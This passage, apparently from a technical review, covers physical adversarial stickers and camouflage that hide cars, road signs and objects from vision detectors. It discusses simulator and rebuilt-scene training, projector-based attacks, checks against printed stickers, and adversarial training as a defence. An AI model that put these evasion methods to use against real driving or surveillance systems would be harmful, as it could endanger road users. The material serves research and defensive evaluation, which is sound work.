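$I_d$ is the car drawn by the differentiable renderer PyTorch3D, with its brightness and contrast randomly changed. $I_p$ is the same view drawn by CARLA, and the mask $P$ is 1 on the camouflaged areas and 0 elsewhere. This is the compositing formula with a simulated image in place of the photograph.

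The simulator records exactly where its camera is, so PAV-Camou doesn't have to estimate a pose from a silhouette. The researchers did have to reconcile the two programs' different scales and origins. CARLA's pictures also never change during training, so the researchers could render all 6,336 training images in advance.

To make the mask, the researchers painted the camouflaged areas one shade of grey and the rest of the car another, rendered the car, and separated the two shades with a brightness threshold. Under strong light, reflections on the bodywork made some bare areas as bright as the camouflaged ones, so the threshold failed to separate them. The researchers solved this by removing every lamp and directional light from the scene used for the mask.

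According to the published algorithm, the camouflage is drawn in that same scene, so its shading doesn't follow the sun in CARLA's picture. Its light varies only through the random changes in brightness and contrast. Much like the composites of Oslund and colleagues, PAV-Camou makes the surroundings realistic but not the light on the sticker.

Even so, the printed camouflage worked well. On average, six detectors found the plain model car in 74.3% of frames, a car with a random pattern in 67.8%, and one with PAV-Camou in 21.4%. The result for the random pattern, which served as a control, suggests that covering the paint accounted for only a small part of the effect.

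The second renderer is not the only reason for this result. CAC, an older method that uses only a differentiable renderer, reached 42.8% in the same test, better than the 51.0% of PAV-Camou without CARLA's pictures (lower is better). CAC was also at a disadvantage because its pattern could not be printed flat, so the researchers printed rendered pictures of the car and cut the camouflage out of them.

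Success in the simulator did not reliably predict the printed result for some detectors. Against SSD, the camouflage lowered precision from 89.3% to 27.6% in simulated images, but the printed version lowered the share of frames with a detection only from 84.1% to 70.5%. These are different measures, so the two drops can't be compared exactly, but most of the effect on SSD seems to have disappeared in print.

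### Gradients for a game engine

PAV-Camou trains on a sticker drawn by the simpler renderer. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, instead put the sticker inside Unreal Engine, the game engine on which CARLA is built. With their software, UNDREAM (October 2025), Unreal draws the sticker with the scene's own light, shadows and weather, and the vision model receives that image.

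Unreal still can't compute gradients. UNDREAM gets them from a copy of the scene in Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, with the camera and object in the same positions. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Unreal renders the scene with the current sticker.
2. The vision model processes the picture, and the program computes how the loss would change with each pixel.
3. Mitsuba converts those pixel gradients into gradients for the sticker's colours.
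4. The program updates the colours and puts the new sticker back into Unreal.

For one sticker colour $s_j$, the calculation amounts to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\approx\sum_p\frac{\partial L}{\partial I^{U}_p}\,\frac{\partial I^{M}_p}{\partial s_j}$$

where $I^U$ is Unreal's picture and $I^M$ is Mitsuba's. The first factor comes from the realistic picture. The second should describe how Unreal's pixels respond to the sticker, but Mitsuba can only supply its own version.

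The substitution causes errors where the two renderers light the sticker differently. If part of the sticker is in shadow in Unreal but not in Mitsuba, raising a colour there by 0.01 might brighten the Unreal picture by 0.003 and the Mitsuba picture by 0.008. The program would then overestimate the effect of changing the shaded colours, although it would still change them in the right direction. This may do little harm with the two attacks Phute and colleagues tried, PGD and Auto-PGD, because in their usual form they use only the sign of each gradient.

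Misalignment is more dangerous because if the object is shifted in the Mitsuba scene, each pixel's gradient goes to the wrong point on the sticker and may have the wrong sign. UNDREAM automatically converts positions and rotations between the two programs. It can also render the object in plain white in Mitsuba so users can check the alignment.

Earlier work put stickers into simulators and estimated the gradients, but Phute and colleagues note that the estimates relied on two-dimensional transformations. UNDREAM accepts any 3D object, and they demonstrated it on a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella.

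In Phute and colleagues' tests, a sticker with unrestricted colours reduced a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. Detection performance also fell sharply, but the exact figure is unclear because the paper's text gives a mean average precision of 6.9%, while the lowest value in its results table is 14.3%. They tested no printed stickers. They also did not compare UNDREAM with training in Mitsuba alone, so the results show that the approximate gradients work but not how much Unreal's more realistic light adds.

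### What a test on renderings can't measure

Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, compared two kinds of training images. They rendered 5,910 scenes of a cargo trailer in Mitsuba and trained a classifier to label each trailer empty, medium or full. The classifier was right on more than 99% of new renderings without stickers.

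They then trained stickers in two ways. In the 3D version, Mitsuba rendered the sticker as part of the scene, with shadows, light reflected from the walls, and cargo in front of it. In the 2D version, Mitsuba rendered the trailer once without a sticker, and the program pasted the sticker on afterwards. The pasted sticker had the right shape because it followed the perspective of the surface, but its lighting was wrong and no object in the scene could cover it.

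| Goal of the sticker | Trained on 2D pastes | Trained in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty trailer look full | 26.51% | 84.94% |
| Make a full trailer look empty | 10.11% | 30.32% |

Training in 3D tripled the success rate for both goals. Hiding cargo was harder, probably because the sticker covers only some of the many visible signs that a trailer is full.

The comparison can't show which sticker would do better in a real trailer. If both were tested in fully rendered scenes, as seems likely, only the 3D sticker was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. In the earlier notation, the test measures $J_p$, a sticker's effect on renderings, while the training gap depends on $J_q$, its effect on photographs of the print.

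The 2D version also differs from compositing onto photographs because its background is rendered. Its sticker is unlit, so it combines weaknesses of both methods. Nder and Hedna leave printed tests to future work. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that light, shadow and occlusion can change what the optimiser learns even when the sticker's shape is correct.

### Objects rebuilt from photographs

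3D Gaussian splatting builds a model of a car from photographs of a real one, whereas a simulator uses a car that someone designed. A program finds matching points in the photographs, places a coloured blob at each, and adjusts the blobs' positions, sizes, shapes, opacity and colours until the rendered views match the photographs.

The gradients used for this adjustment can also train a camouflage. PGA (Lou and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a whole scene this way and optimises only the blobs on the target's surface. It needs no separate 3D model of the object, and the surroundings come from the same photographs.

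The 2026 paper compares PGA with older methods in CARLA, using simulated pictures instead of photographs. The camouflages were trained against YOLOv3. PGA lowered that detector's average precision to 0.032, while RAUCA-E2E lowered it to 0.112. Across all six detectors, however, RAUCA-E2E did better, with a mean of 0.133 to PGA's 0.157. The rebuilt scene helped most against the detector used in training, and its advantage did not extend to the others.

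PGA is the earlier version whose camouflage could show different patterns from different sides, because each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction. In a simple form, that colour is

$$c(v)=k_0+k_1v$$

where $v$ runs from $-1$ for a camera on the right to $1$ for one on the left. If $k_0=0.60$ and $k_1=0.15$, the blob has a brightness of 0.75 from the left and 0.45 from the right. The value of $k_1$ records where the light was, but the program stores it as part of the car's colour.

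During sticker training, the optimiser can change both $k_0$ and $k_1$. It might set $k_0=0.50$ and $k_1=0.40$, making the blob almost white (0.90) from the left and almost black (0.10) from the right. A printer can print the blob in only one colour, such as the middle value of 0.50, which may not fool the detector from either side.

Fixing $k_1$ at its original value would prevent this, but the car would keep the lighting from the day it was photographed, so training would cover many views of the camouflage but only one kind of lighting.

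### Separating colour from light

R-PGA, which followed in March 2026, stores the surface colour separately from the light. Each blob has a colour, a roughness, a value for how metallic it is, and a direction it faces. The renderer computes the blob's appearance from these properties and an environment map, a picture of the light arriving from every direction like the one Debevec made with his mirrored ball. It also estimates light reflected from nearby surfaces. The optimiser changes only the surface colour, and the researchers can change the environment map to train under different light.

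Separating a surface's colour from the light falling on it is uncertain because different combinations of the two can look identical. A surface that scatters 0.80 of the light under an illumination of 0.40 has a brightness of 0.32, and so does one that scatters 0.40 under an illumination of 0.80. Choosing the wrong combination matters once a sticker replaces the surface, because the sticker's contrasts would be twice as strong under the brighter light. Photographs from many angles help to separate highlights from colour, but they can't determine the overall brightness by themselves.

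Despite the elaborate renderer, R-PGA keeps most of the photographed car. Its foreground formula is

$$I_{\text{fg}}=Y\odot M_{\text{tar}}+t\odot(M_{\text{obj}}-M_{\text{tar}})$$

where $Y$ is the rendering of the rebuilt car and $t$ is the photograph. $M_{\text{obj}}$ covers the whole car, and $M_{\text{tar}}$ covers only the area that will carry the camouflage. A second step adds the background:

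$$I=I_{\text{fg}}\odot M_{\text{obj}}+I_{\text{bg}}\odot(1-M_{\text{obj}})$$

Pixels on the camouflage, where both masks are 1, come from the rendering. Pixels on bare parts of the car, where $M_{\text{obj}}-M_{\text{tar}}$ is 1, come from the photograph. All other pixels come from the generated background. If the photographed background were kept, this would be the compositing formula of Oslund and colleagues without the random noise.

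The masks also come from the photographs. Lou and colleagues put plain stickers in a distinctive colour, such as red, on the car before photographing it, and a segmentation program outlined them in each picture. The outlines show where the camouflage belongs without a silhouette match. If something stood in front of the coloured area, a correct outline would exclude that object, which solves the occlusion problem that arises with masks from a 3D model. However, moving the camouflage to another part of the car would require new photographs.

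Because it uses photographed pixels, the formula as written also restricts the camera to positions where the photographs were taken, so the method can't use the new views that the rebuilt car could provide. It keeps the original lighting on the parts of the car without camouflage, too. If the new environment map changes noon to dusk, the camouflage and background darken, but the rest of the car still looks sunlit.

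The image-translation network generates an image of how the photographed background might look in the new light. Its inputs are the original background, the new environment map, and the difference between the foreground before and after relighting, which indicates how the light has changed. Lou and colleagues trained it on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images showing the same scenes in different weather. The network therefore learned how light behaves from a simulator, although they criticise earlier methods for relying on simulators such as CARLA.

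Part of R-PGA's advantage comes from training more often on the conditions where the camouflage works least well, which is separate from making the images realistic. The program keeps a table that scores the difficulty of each combination of view, distance and light. With the published setting, a combination scoring one unit higher than another comes up about 2.7 times as often. Without this step, average precision in the simulator rose from 0.068 to 0.097. This weakened the camouflage less than removing either of the lighting components did, but still considerably.

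The paper also offers a proof that this sampling limits the worst case. If $L_i$ is the loss in condition $i$, the sampling follows the gradient of

$$\tau\log\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp(L_i/\tau)$$

which is never more than $\tau\log M$ above the largest loss. The proof assumes that the table holds the current losses, whereas it actually holds averages that include old ones. The limit is loose, too. With the published $\tau=1$ and, for example, 1,000 conditions, $\tau\log M$ is 6.9, while a detector's confidence in one image can't exceed 1. The simulator result is better evidence for this step than the proof.

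### How much of the gain reached the model car

The raw scores from the model-car test can't be compared with those from the simulator, because YOLOv3 detected the plain model car much more reliably (0.913) than the plain simulated one (0.525). Dividing each score by the plain car's score in the same test roughly corrects for this. The table includes ACTIVE, the 2023 method discussed earlier, and two methods from 2025, GCAC and GRAC, which mainly change how the optimiser uses its gradients. Lower figures mean stronger camouflage.

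| Method | Share of the plain car's score left in the simulator | Share left on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| DTA (2022) | 66% | 91% |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 37% | 36% |
| GCAC (2025) | 23% | 62% |
| GRAC (2025) | 29% | 69% |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 21% | 38% |
| R-PGA (2026) | 4% | 31% |

R-PGA was the strongest in both tests, but its lead over ACTIVE shrank from 33 percentage points to 5. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA-E2E the closest rival on the model car, although ACTIVE did slightly better in their own results.

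Every method from 2025 and 2026 was weaker on the model car than in the simulator, while ACTIVE was not. An optimiser that gained part of its strength by exploiting errors in the simulated images would produce this result. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one team testing one detector on one model car, which was photographed from different angles than the simulated car. It is also unclear whether the printed R-PGA pattern was trained on photographs of the model car or on simulator images. If it was trained on photographs, the simulator and model-car figures are for two different patterns.

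### Training before a real camera

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* removes the simulation. Its method, PAPLA, uses a projector and a camera pointed at the object. In each cycle, the projector shows the current pattern, the camera takes a picture, and an existing attack algorithm updates the pattern to lower the detector's confidence. Because the training images are photographs, they capture the real object and lighting, along with the effects of the lens and sensor noise.

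No program can compute gradients through a real projector and camera, so the update presumably shifts each projected colour in the direction that the detector's gradient gives for the matching pixel in the photograph. This works as long as making the projected pattern redder also makes the photograph redder at the same place.

The researchers compared the projected patterns with printed stickers they had trained digitally. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence in each object. The last column gives the higher of the two scores from the lenses of a stereo camera.

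| Object | Printed sticker, one lens | Projected pattern, one lens | Projected pattern, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Toy car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patterns were far stronger than the printed stickers, but the two differed in both training and display. The projected pattern was trained in front of the camera, and the printed one was trained digitally. A projector adds light and can make a pattern brighter than ink on paper. It also lit the surroundings, and pictures with projected patterns differed from the plain scene about four times as much as pictures with printed stickers did. The researchers could have isolated the effect of training by also projecting the digitally trained pattern, or by printing the one trained in front of the camera.

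The two-lens results show that the patterns depend closely on the viewpoint. Some increase is expected, because a second lens gives the detector another chance. But a confidence of 0.59 in the car means the pattern worked much less well from a position only slightly to one side.

The results also depended on the camera's distance and the surface's colour. In 81 runs with the toy car, the median drop in confidence was less than 1% with the camera at 0.5 metres, 16% at 1 metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so the best results came near the limit of the detector's range. A projected pattern hid white, light grey and yellow cups completely, but lowered the detector's confidence in a blue one by only 45%.

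Outdoors, PAPLA reduced a detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to zero and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The scores jumped up and down during training because the scene kept changing. The method can't be used on moving objects, or on hollow ones such as bicycles, which have no surface to project onto.

Each update needs at least one new photograph, which makes training slow. If each update took one second, 1,000 updates from a single camera position would take about 17 minutes. Averaging over 12 positions at every update would require 12,000 photographs and almost as many camera movements. Training in the real world therefore tends to produce a pattern for one scene.

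### The methods side by side

No published test with printed stickers appears to compare compositing onto photographs with any of the more elaborate methods on the same object. The figures in the last column of the table can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different objects and vision models and measure different things: errors by a classifier, frames in which a detector finds a car, or average precision.

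| Method | Range of views | Control of light | Gradients | Photographs needed | Evidence on printed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositing onto photographs | Photographed views, with small shifts | Fixed by the photograph; the sticker needs relighting | Through the rendered sticker | 7 to 16 per object in the 2022 tests | Classifier wrong in 94.9% of photographs, against 79.4% for stickers trained on renderings |
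| Learned light (DTA, RAUCA) | Any view in the simulator | Conditions the network has learned | Through the network; RAUCA also uses a renderer | None | Average precision on a model car down from 0.913 to 0.833 (DTA) and 0.345 (RAUCA-E2E) |
| PAV-Camou | Any view in the simulator | Simulator's light on the surroundings, random brightness on the sticker | Through the simpler renderer | None | Model car found in 21.4% of frames, against 74.3% without camouflage |
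| UNDREAM | Any view in the game engine | Full, including weather | Approximate, through a matching Mitsuba scene | None | None |
| Full 3D scenes (cargo study) | Any view in the 3D scene | Full | Directly through Mitsuba | None | None |
| Gaussian splatting (PGA) | New views close to the photographed ones | Fixed by the photographs | Directly through the rebuilt scene | A set from many angles | Not part of the 2026 model-car test |
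| R-PGA | Photographed views, if the formula is applied as written | Adjustable on the sticker, generated in the background | Through the rendered sticker | A set from many angles | Average precision on a model car down from 0.913 to 0.284 |
| Training before a real camera (PAPLA) | One camera position per run | Only the light actually present | Through the detector only | At least one per update | None, because the trained patterns were projected |

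## Checking simulated stickers against printed ones

Composites, simulators and rebuilt scenes all show stickers that nobody has printed. To learn whether such images predict what a printed sticker does, a tester has to print some stickers, photograph them, and simulate the same views. Comparing only the overall success rates isn't enough, because a simulation can overstate a sticker's success from the side, understate it from the front, and still get the average right.

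### Matched photographs

The tester fixes the camera in place, photographs the object, attaches the printed sticker and takes a second photograph. A program then adds the simulated sticker to the first photograph. The two stickered images have the same object, background, camera pose and light, so they differ mainly in the sticker itself and how the program drew it. The tester also uses the clean photograph to exclude views that the model gets wrong even without a sticker.

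Shrestha and colleagues photographed die-cast model vehicles in pairs like this. Model vehicles can replace full-size ones because an object's size in a photograph depends on its length $L$, its distance $d$ and the focal length $f$, measured in pixels:

$$L_{\text{px}}=\frac{fL}{d}$$

A car 4.5 metres long at a distance of 45 metres covers as many pixels as a 9-centimetre model at 90 centimetres. But the grain of the print and the camera's depth of focus don't shrink with the model, so the two photographs won't match exactly.

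The session also shows that pose data can easily go wrong. The researchers planned to calculate the camera's pose from a printed frame of markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly. In the photographs, its width was 0.55 times its height, when the two should have been equal. The researchers recovered the distance by rearranging the formula above, using the vehicle's known length and the focal length stored in the image file. This method doesn't give the viewing angle, so a tester who wants results by angle should check the markers before taking the other photographs.

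A fixed exposure makes the pixels easier to compare, but a tester needs some pairs with automatic exposure to include the darkening that a bright sticker can cause.

### Pixels, then outputs, then success rates

Comparing the pixels first helps show what is wrong with a simulation. A program aligns the simulated image with a photograph of the printed sticker and subtracts the colours inside the sticker's outline. If the simulated sticker is too bright everywhere, the relighting is probably wrong. If the errors follow the boundaries between colours, the sticker may have the wrong shape or position, or the simulated image may be sharper than the photograph.

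A small pixel error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model. In the road-sign tests, relighting methods with almost the same colour error led to different detection scores. The tester therefore runs the vision model on both images and compares its confidence in the correct answer before counting successes.

Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the model's confidence falls below 0.50. If the simulated sticker lowers it to 0.10 and the printed one to 0.48, both succeed, although the printed one is much weaker. If they lower it to 0.49 and 0.51, only the simulated sticker succeeds, although the model's confidence is almost the same in both cases.

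*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* argues that success rates over video frames don't allow a fair comparison between stickers. Its researchers instead placed each sticker in the same position, at the same size and orientation, and averaged the highest detection score from each frame. This keeps information that a success count discards, but an average may still not show where a simulation fails. For example, the average confidences in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* don't show whether printing weakened every sticker a little or a few of them completely.

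The tester compares success rates last, both overall and by angle, distance and light. The groups should be few, broad and chosen before the tester sees the results, because fifty views split into ten groups leave only five in each. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

### An example with 50 pairs

In a hypothetical test, a tester photographs a mug from 50 camera positions, with and without a printed sticker, and simulates the sticker on each clean photograph. The model recognises the mug in all 50 clean photographs.

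| | Print succeeds | Print fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation succeeds | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Simulation fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The simulated sticker succeeds in 80% of views and the printed one in 60%, so the measurement gap is 20 percentage points. The two agree in $28+8=36$ views, or 72%. That is less impressive than it sounds. Two unrelated tests with the same success rates would agree by chance in

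$$0.80\times0.60+0.20\times0.40=0.56$$

or 56% of views.

The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the printed result. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ views, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.60$, $n=50$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The printed sticker may therefore work slightly less than half the time or nearly three quarters of the time.

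An exact McNemar test shows whether the gap between simulation and print could be due to chance. It uses only the 14 views in which they disagree. If the simulation had no tendency to overstate or understate the sticker, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer going the print's way is

$$\frac{1+14+91}{2^{14}}=0.0065$$

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives $p\approx0.013$. So the simulation probably overstates the sticker's effect, but the size of the gap is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 6 to 34 points.

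The McNemar test detects whether views succeed more often in simulation than in print, or the reverse, so a high $p$-value would not show that the simulation is accurate. If 10 views had succeeded only in simulation and another 10 only in print, $p$ would be 1, even though the simulation would have been wrong in 20 of the 50 views. The agreement rate measures how often the simulation gets individual views right.

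The table also shows how well a single simulated result predicts the printed one. The printed sticker succeeded in 28 of the 40 views (70%) where the simulated one did. It also succeeded in 2 of the 10 views where the simulated one failed, and a defender who tested only in simulation would have wrongly judged those 2 safe.

### Why video frames can't count as separate tests

These calculations assume that each pair adds independent information. Neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same view, so their results tend to match. Counting every pair in the example twice would add no evidence and leave the rates unchanged, but it would lower the McNemar test's $p$-value from 0.013 to about 0.0002.

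The intervals become too narrow in the same way. Suppose the 50 views were ten frames from each of five videos, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results of any two frames in the same video. They would then hold about as much information as

$$\frac{50}{1+(10-1)\times0.5}\approx9$$

independent views, and the interval for the printed sticker would widen to roughly 30 to 84%.

A bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole videos, objects or sessions at random, with repeats, and recalculating the result each time. In their simulated tests, Shrestha and colleagues drew whole vehicles, because many views of one parked vehicle aren't independent. They had only three test vehicles, so one draw in nine consisted of the same vehicle three times. As a result, their 95% intervals could exclude zero only if a sticker had an effect on every vehicle separately, no matter how many pictures of each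 vehicle they used.

A different formula applies when a printed sticker never succeeds. After $n$ independent failures, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Shrestha and colleagues reported an upper limit of 0.133 for their printed stickers, which corresponds to 21 failures. The result is inconclusive because this limit is above the simulated rate of 0.121. If the photographs were independent, three more failures would have excluded the simulated rate and provided evidence that the simulation was too optimistic.

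### Synthetic signs against composites

A paired test shows whether one simulation matches a print. In the 2023 revision of their road-sign benchmark, REAP, Hingun and colleagues examined how much the choice of simulation matters. Their simpler test pasted a clean, synthetic picture of each type of sign into street photographs at a random position with a small random rotation. Their more realistic test composited the stickers onto the real signs in REAP's photographs.

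The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the detector had found the same sign without the sticker. They adjusted the detectors' confidence thresholds so that, before any attack, each detector missed the same share of synthetic signs as real ones. The table shows the average success rate of small stickers across 11 classes of sign.

| Detector | Synthetic signs | Composites on real photographs | Difference |
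|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 33.9 points |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 49.7 points |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 28.9 points |

The differences varied greatly between classes. Against Faster R-CNN, success on small diamond-shaped signs fell only from 99.9% to 89.1%, but on circular signs it fell from 98.8% to 26.2%. Circular signs make up more than half of the benchmark, so averaging over signs rather than classes would show a larger difference.

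Hingun and colleagues conclude that synthetic results don't predict success on real photographs and that the classes don't keep the same order. Their figures by class only partly support this. The rank correlation between the synthetic and real results, calculated from those figures, is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF, where 1 means the classes have the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The synthetic tests therefore did separate the most resistant classes from the rest.

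Tests on synthetic signs were much less useful for finding the most vulnerable signs. Stickers succeeded against YOLOF 100% of the time in seven classes of synthetic signs, but their success rates on composites ranged from 25.4% to 89.0% in the same classes.

A ceiling of this kind can also make two tests' results seem closer. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, the difference for another detector, YOLOv5, was 27.8 points with the smallest stickers and 15.0 with the largest. The largest stickers succeeded on every synthetic sign, so the synthetic success rate could not go any higher.

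The synthetic results also depended on arbitrary settings. Changing the range of random rotations altered the success rate by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

### Two gaps in one figure

The differences in the table are not pure measurement gaps, because Hingun and colleagues optimised each sticker on the type of image used to test it. Let $a$ be a sticker trained on synthetic signs and $b$ one trained on composites. If $J_{\text{syn}}$ and $J_{\text{comp}}$ are the success rates on the two types of image, the published difference is

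$$J_{\text{syn}}(a)-J_{\text{comp}}(b)=\big[J_{\text{syn}}(a)-J_{\text{comp}}(a)\big]-\big[J_{\text{comp}}(b)-J_{\text{comp}}(a)\big]$$

If composites are used in place of real photographs, the first bracket is the measurement gap of sticker $a$ and the second is the training gap. The published figure is the measurement gap minus the training gap. Sticker $b$ should normally do at least as well on composites as sticker $a$, so the figure probably understates how much synthetic tests exaggerate a sticker's effectiveness.

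For example, if the synthetic sticker for Faster R-CNN had succeeded on 25% of the composites, its measurement gap would have been $73.1-25=48.1$ points and the training gap would have been $39.2-25=14.2$ points. The difference between the two gaps would still be the published 33.9 points.

Separating the two requires $J_{\text{comp}}(a)$, the success of synthetic stickers on composites. Hingun and colleagues report it only for detectors they had trained to resist stickers: 2.7% for Faster R-CNN, 12.2% for YOLOF and 0.4% for DINO. With the attack they used in most of their experiments, stickers trained on composites reached 5.1% on the resistant Faster R-CNN and 12.7% on the YOLOF, which suggests training gaps of about 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points.

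We can learn little about ordinary detectors from those gaps, because the advantage of better training is hard to measure when hardly any sticker works. The 2022 ablation with printed stickers, where training on composites beat training on renderings by 15.5 points on average, is better evidence that the type of training image matters.

### Composites are simulations too

No one had printed the stickers used to measure the REAP success rates. A sceptic can fairly object that the benchmark compares a crude simulation with a better one and treats the better one as reality. Hingun and colleagues used 44 pairs of real photographs to check whether the simulated stickers had the right corners and colours, but they report no attack success rates for those pairs, so the photographs don't resolve the objection.

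Running the detectors on those photographs would have been a useful start. If a printed sticker had succeeded in 17 of 44 pairs (39%), the 95% interval would have been about 26 to 53%, which excludes the 73% measured on synthetic signs but not 50%. The true uncertainty would be greater because the pairs showed only 11 signs in four places.

Composites can also overstate how often stickers work. In the 2020 face recognition tests, impersonation stickers succeeded far more often on composites than in front of a camera. The REAP composites may overstate success too, in which case the synthetic tests exaggerate it even more than the table suggests. But for some views the composites could instead understate success, as a later comparison with printed stickers showed.

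### A rebuilt scene against the printed sticker

In May 2026 Yuan and Zhang compared simulated and printed stickers view by view. Their system, AdvScene, rebuilds a real scene with Gaussian splatting so a tester can see a finished sticker from new positions. They tested it on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder.

For each object, AdvScene photographed the scene without a sticker and reconstructed it in 3D. It then computed a sticker from one view and added it to the reconstruction. The blobs that made up the object's surface were too coarse to show the sticker's fine detail, so AdvScene changed their colour and opacity and added small new ones.

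Yuan and Zhang then printed the same sticker, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They estimated the camera pose of each photograph and rendered the rebuilt scene from that pose. As a baseline, they also laid a flat, geometrically transformed sticker over a clean rendering from the same pose. One vision transformer classified all the images, and an image counted as a success if the model gave it the label the researchers had chosen.

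The overall success rate was 45.26% for the printed stickers, 45.96% in AdvScene's rebuilt scenes and 51.72% for the flat overlays. Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the difference from the printed rate, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlays. The errors are larger when the rates are broken down by distance and angle.

| Distance | Angle | Printed sticker | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
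|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |

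The flat overlays overstated the risk only within a metre and at angles beyond 15 degrees. In the other six groups they understated it, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate. With every group weighted equally, the average error was 19.0 points for the overlays and 6.3 for AdvScene.

AdvScene was accurate up to three metres, but beyond that it overstated attack success by 17 and 15 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction or the estimated pose matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They used the comparison as a calibration and focused their later tests on shorter distances.

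The overlays used a rendered background and had no 3D model to shape the sticker. A composite like those of Oslund and colleagues should avoid the overlays' largest error, so these results don't show that composites fail at wide angles.

Even the 99.30% figure doesn't measure agreement on individual views. In the 50-pair example, consistency would be 80%, because the rates are 20 points apart, but the simulation and the print agree in only 72% of views. Consistency can never be lower than agreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel when only the overall rates are compared. Yuan and Zhang had matched images and could have published a table of paired outcomes, which would have shown how many views AdvScene got right.

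Their comparison of appearance is also incomplete. In the views used to compute the stickers, the average colour error was 0.137 between clean renderings and photographs, and 0.101 between the rendered sticker and its digital file. Neither figure measures the difference between the rendered sticker and a photograph of the printed one, so a colour shift in the printer would not affect either one.

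After the calibration, Yuan and Zhang used AdvScene to test stickers in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. They varied nine aspects of the camera and its position, with 91 values for each and three noisy versions of every value. This gave 2,457 views per scene, which would be impractical to photograph for every printed sticker. They subtracted the clean scene's error rate when measuring untargeted attacks on classifiers and attacks that hide objects from detectors.

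Success was usually highest near the view used to compute the sticker and fell as the camera moved away. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less than changing its direction or distance, because the sticker's visible shape and size stayed much the same. In the driving scenes, the results differed between left and right because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera left could hide more of the sticker, while moving it right revealed more. For a driving system, views along the vehicle's path are therefore a better test than views spread evenly around the sign.

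The calibration doesn't cover all of these later tests. It used one classifier and stickers aimed at a specific label, whereas the later tests included other classifiers and two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The detectors responded differently to the same changes of view, so AdvScene's accuracy with the vision transformer may not carry over to them. Before relying on a rebuilt scene to test a detector, a tester needs to run that detector on matched photographs.

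Simulated stickers would also need to be checked against photographs of printed ones taken in different lighting. A scene rebuilt from photographs taken at noon could match the printed sticker at that hour but not at dusk. Yuan and Zhang did not model changes in lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur or the shine of the print.

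## Training vision models to resist stickers with composited images

A simulated sticker that fools a model can also help train it to resist such stickers. In practice, adversarial training approximates the earlier min-max formula one small batch of photographs at a time, always keeping the correct labels.

### The training loop

Each round runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and places a sticker in each.
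2. It strengthens the stickers for a few steps while the model's weights stay fixed.
3. It updates the weights to lower the model's loss on the stickered photographs.
4. It starts again with the next batch, because the updated model may have different weaknesses.

One strengthening step changes the sticker's colours by

$$s\leftarrow\Pi\Big(s+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(f_\theta(A(s,x,t)),y)\big)\Big)$$

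where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any colour that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. The gradient passes through the composite just as it does in sticker training, but the sticker has only a few steps to improve.

Each step of optimizing a sticker requires another pass through the model, so training with five steps and one weight update takes roughly six times as much computation as usual. Hingun and colleagues used five steps to harden their road-sign detectors. They started from the stickers saved during the previous pass through the training data, so the stickers could keep improving.

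*PBCAT* (2025) reduces computation by obtaining the gradients for both the sticker and the weights from a single calculation. It repeats each batch eight times with a step size of 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so a colour can go from no change to the limit of 64. The total computation is then close to that of ordinary training.

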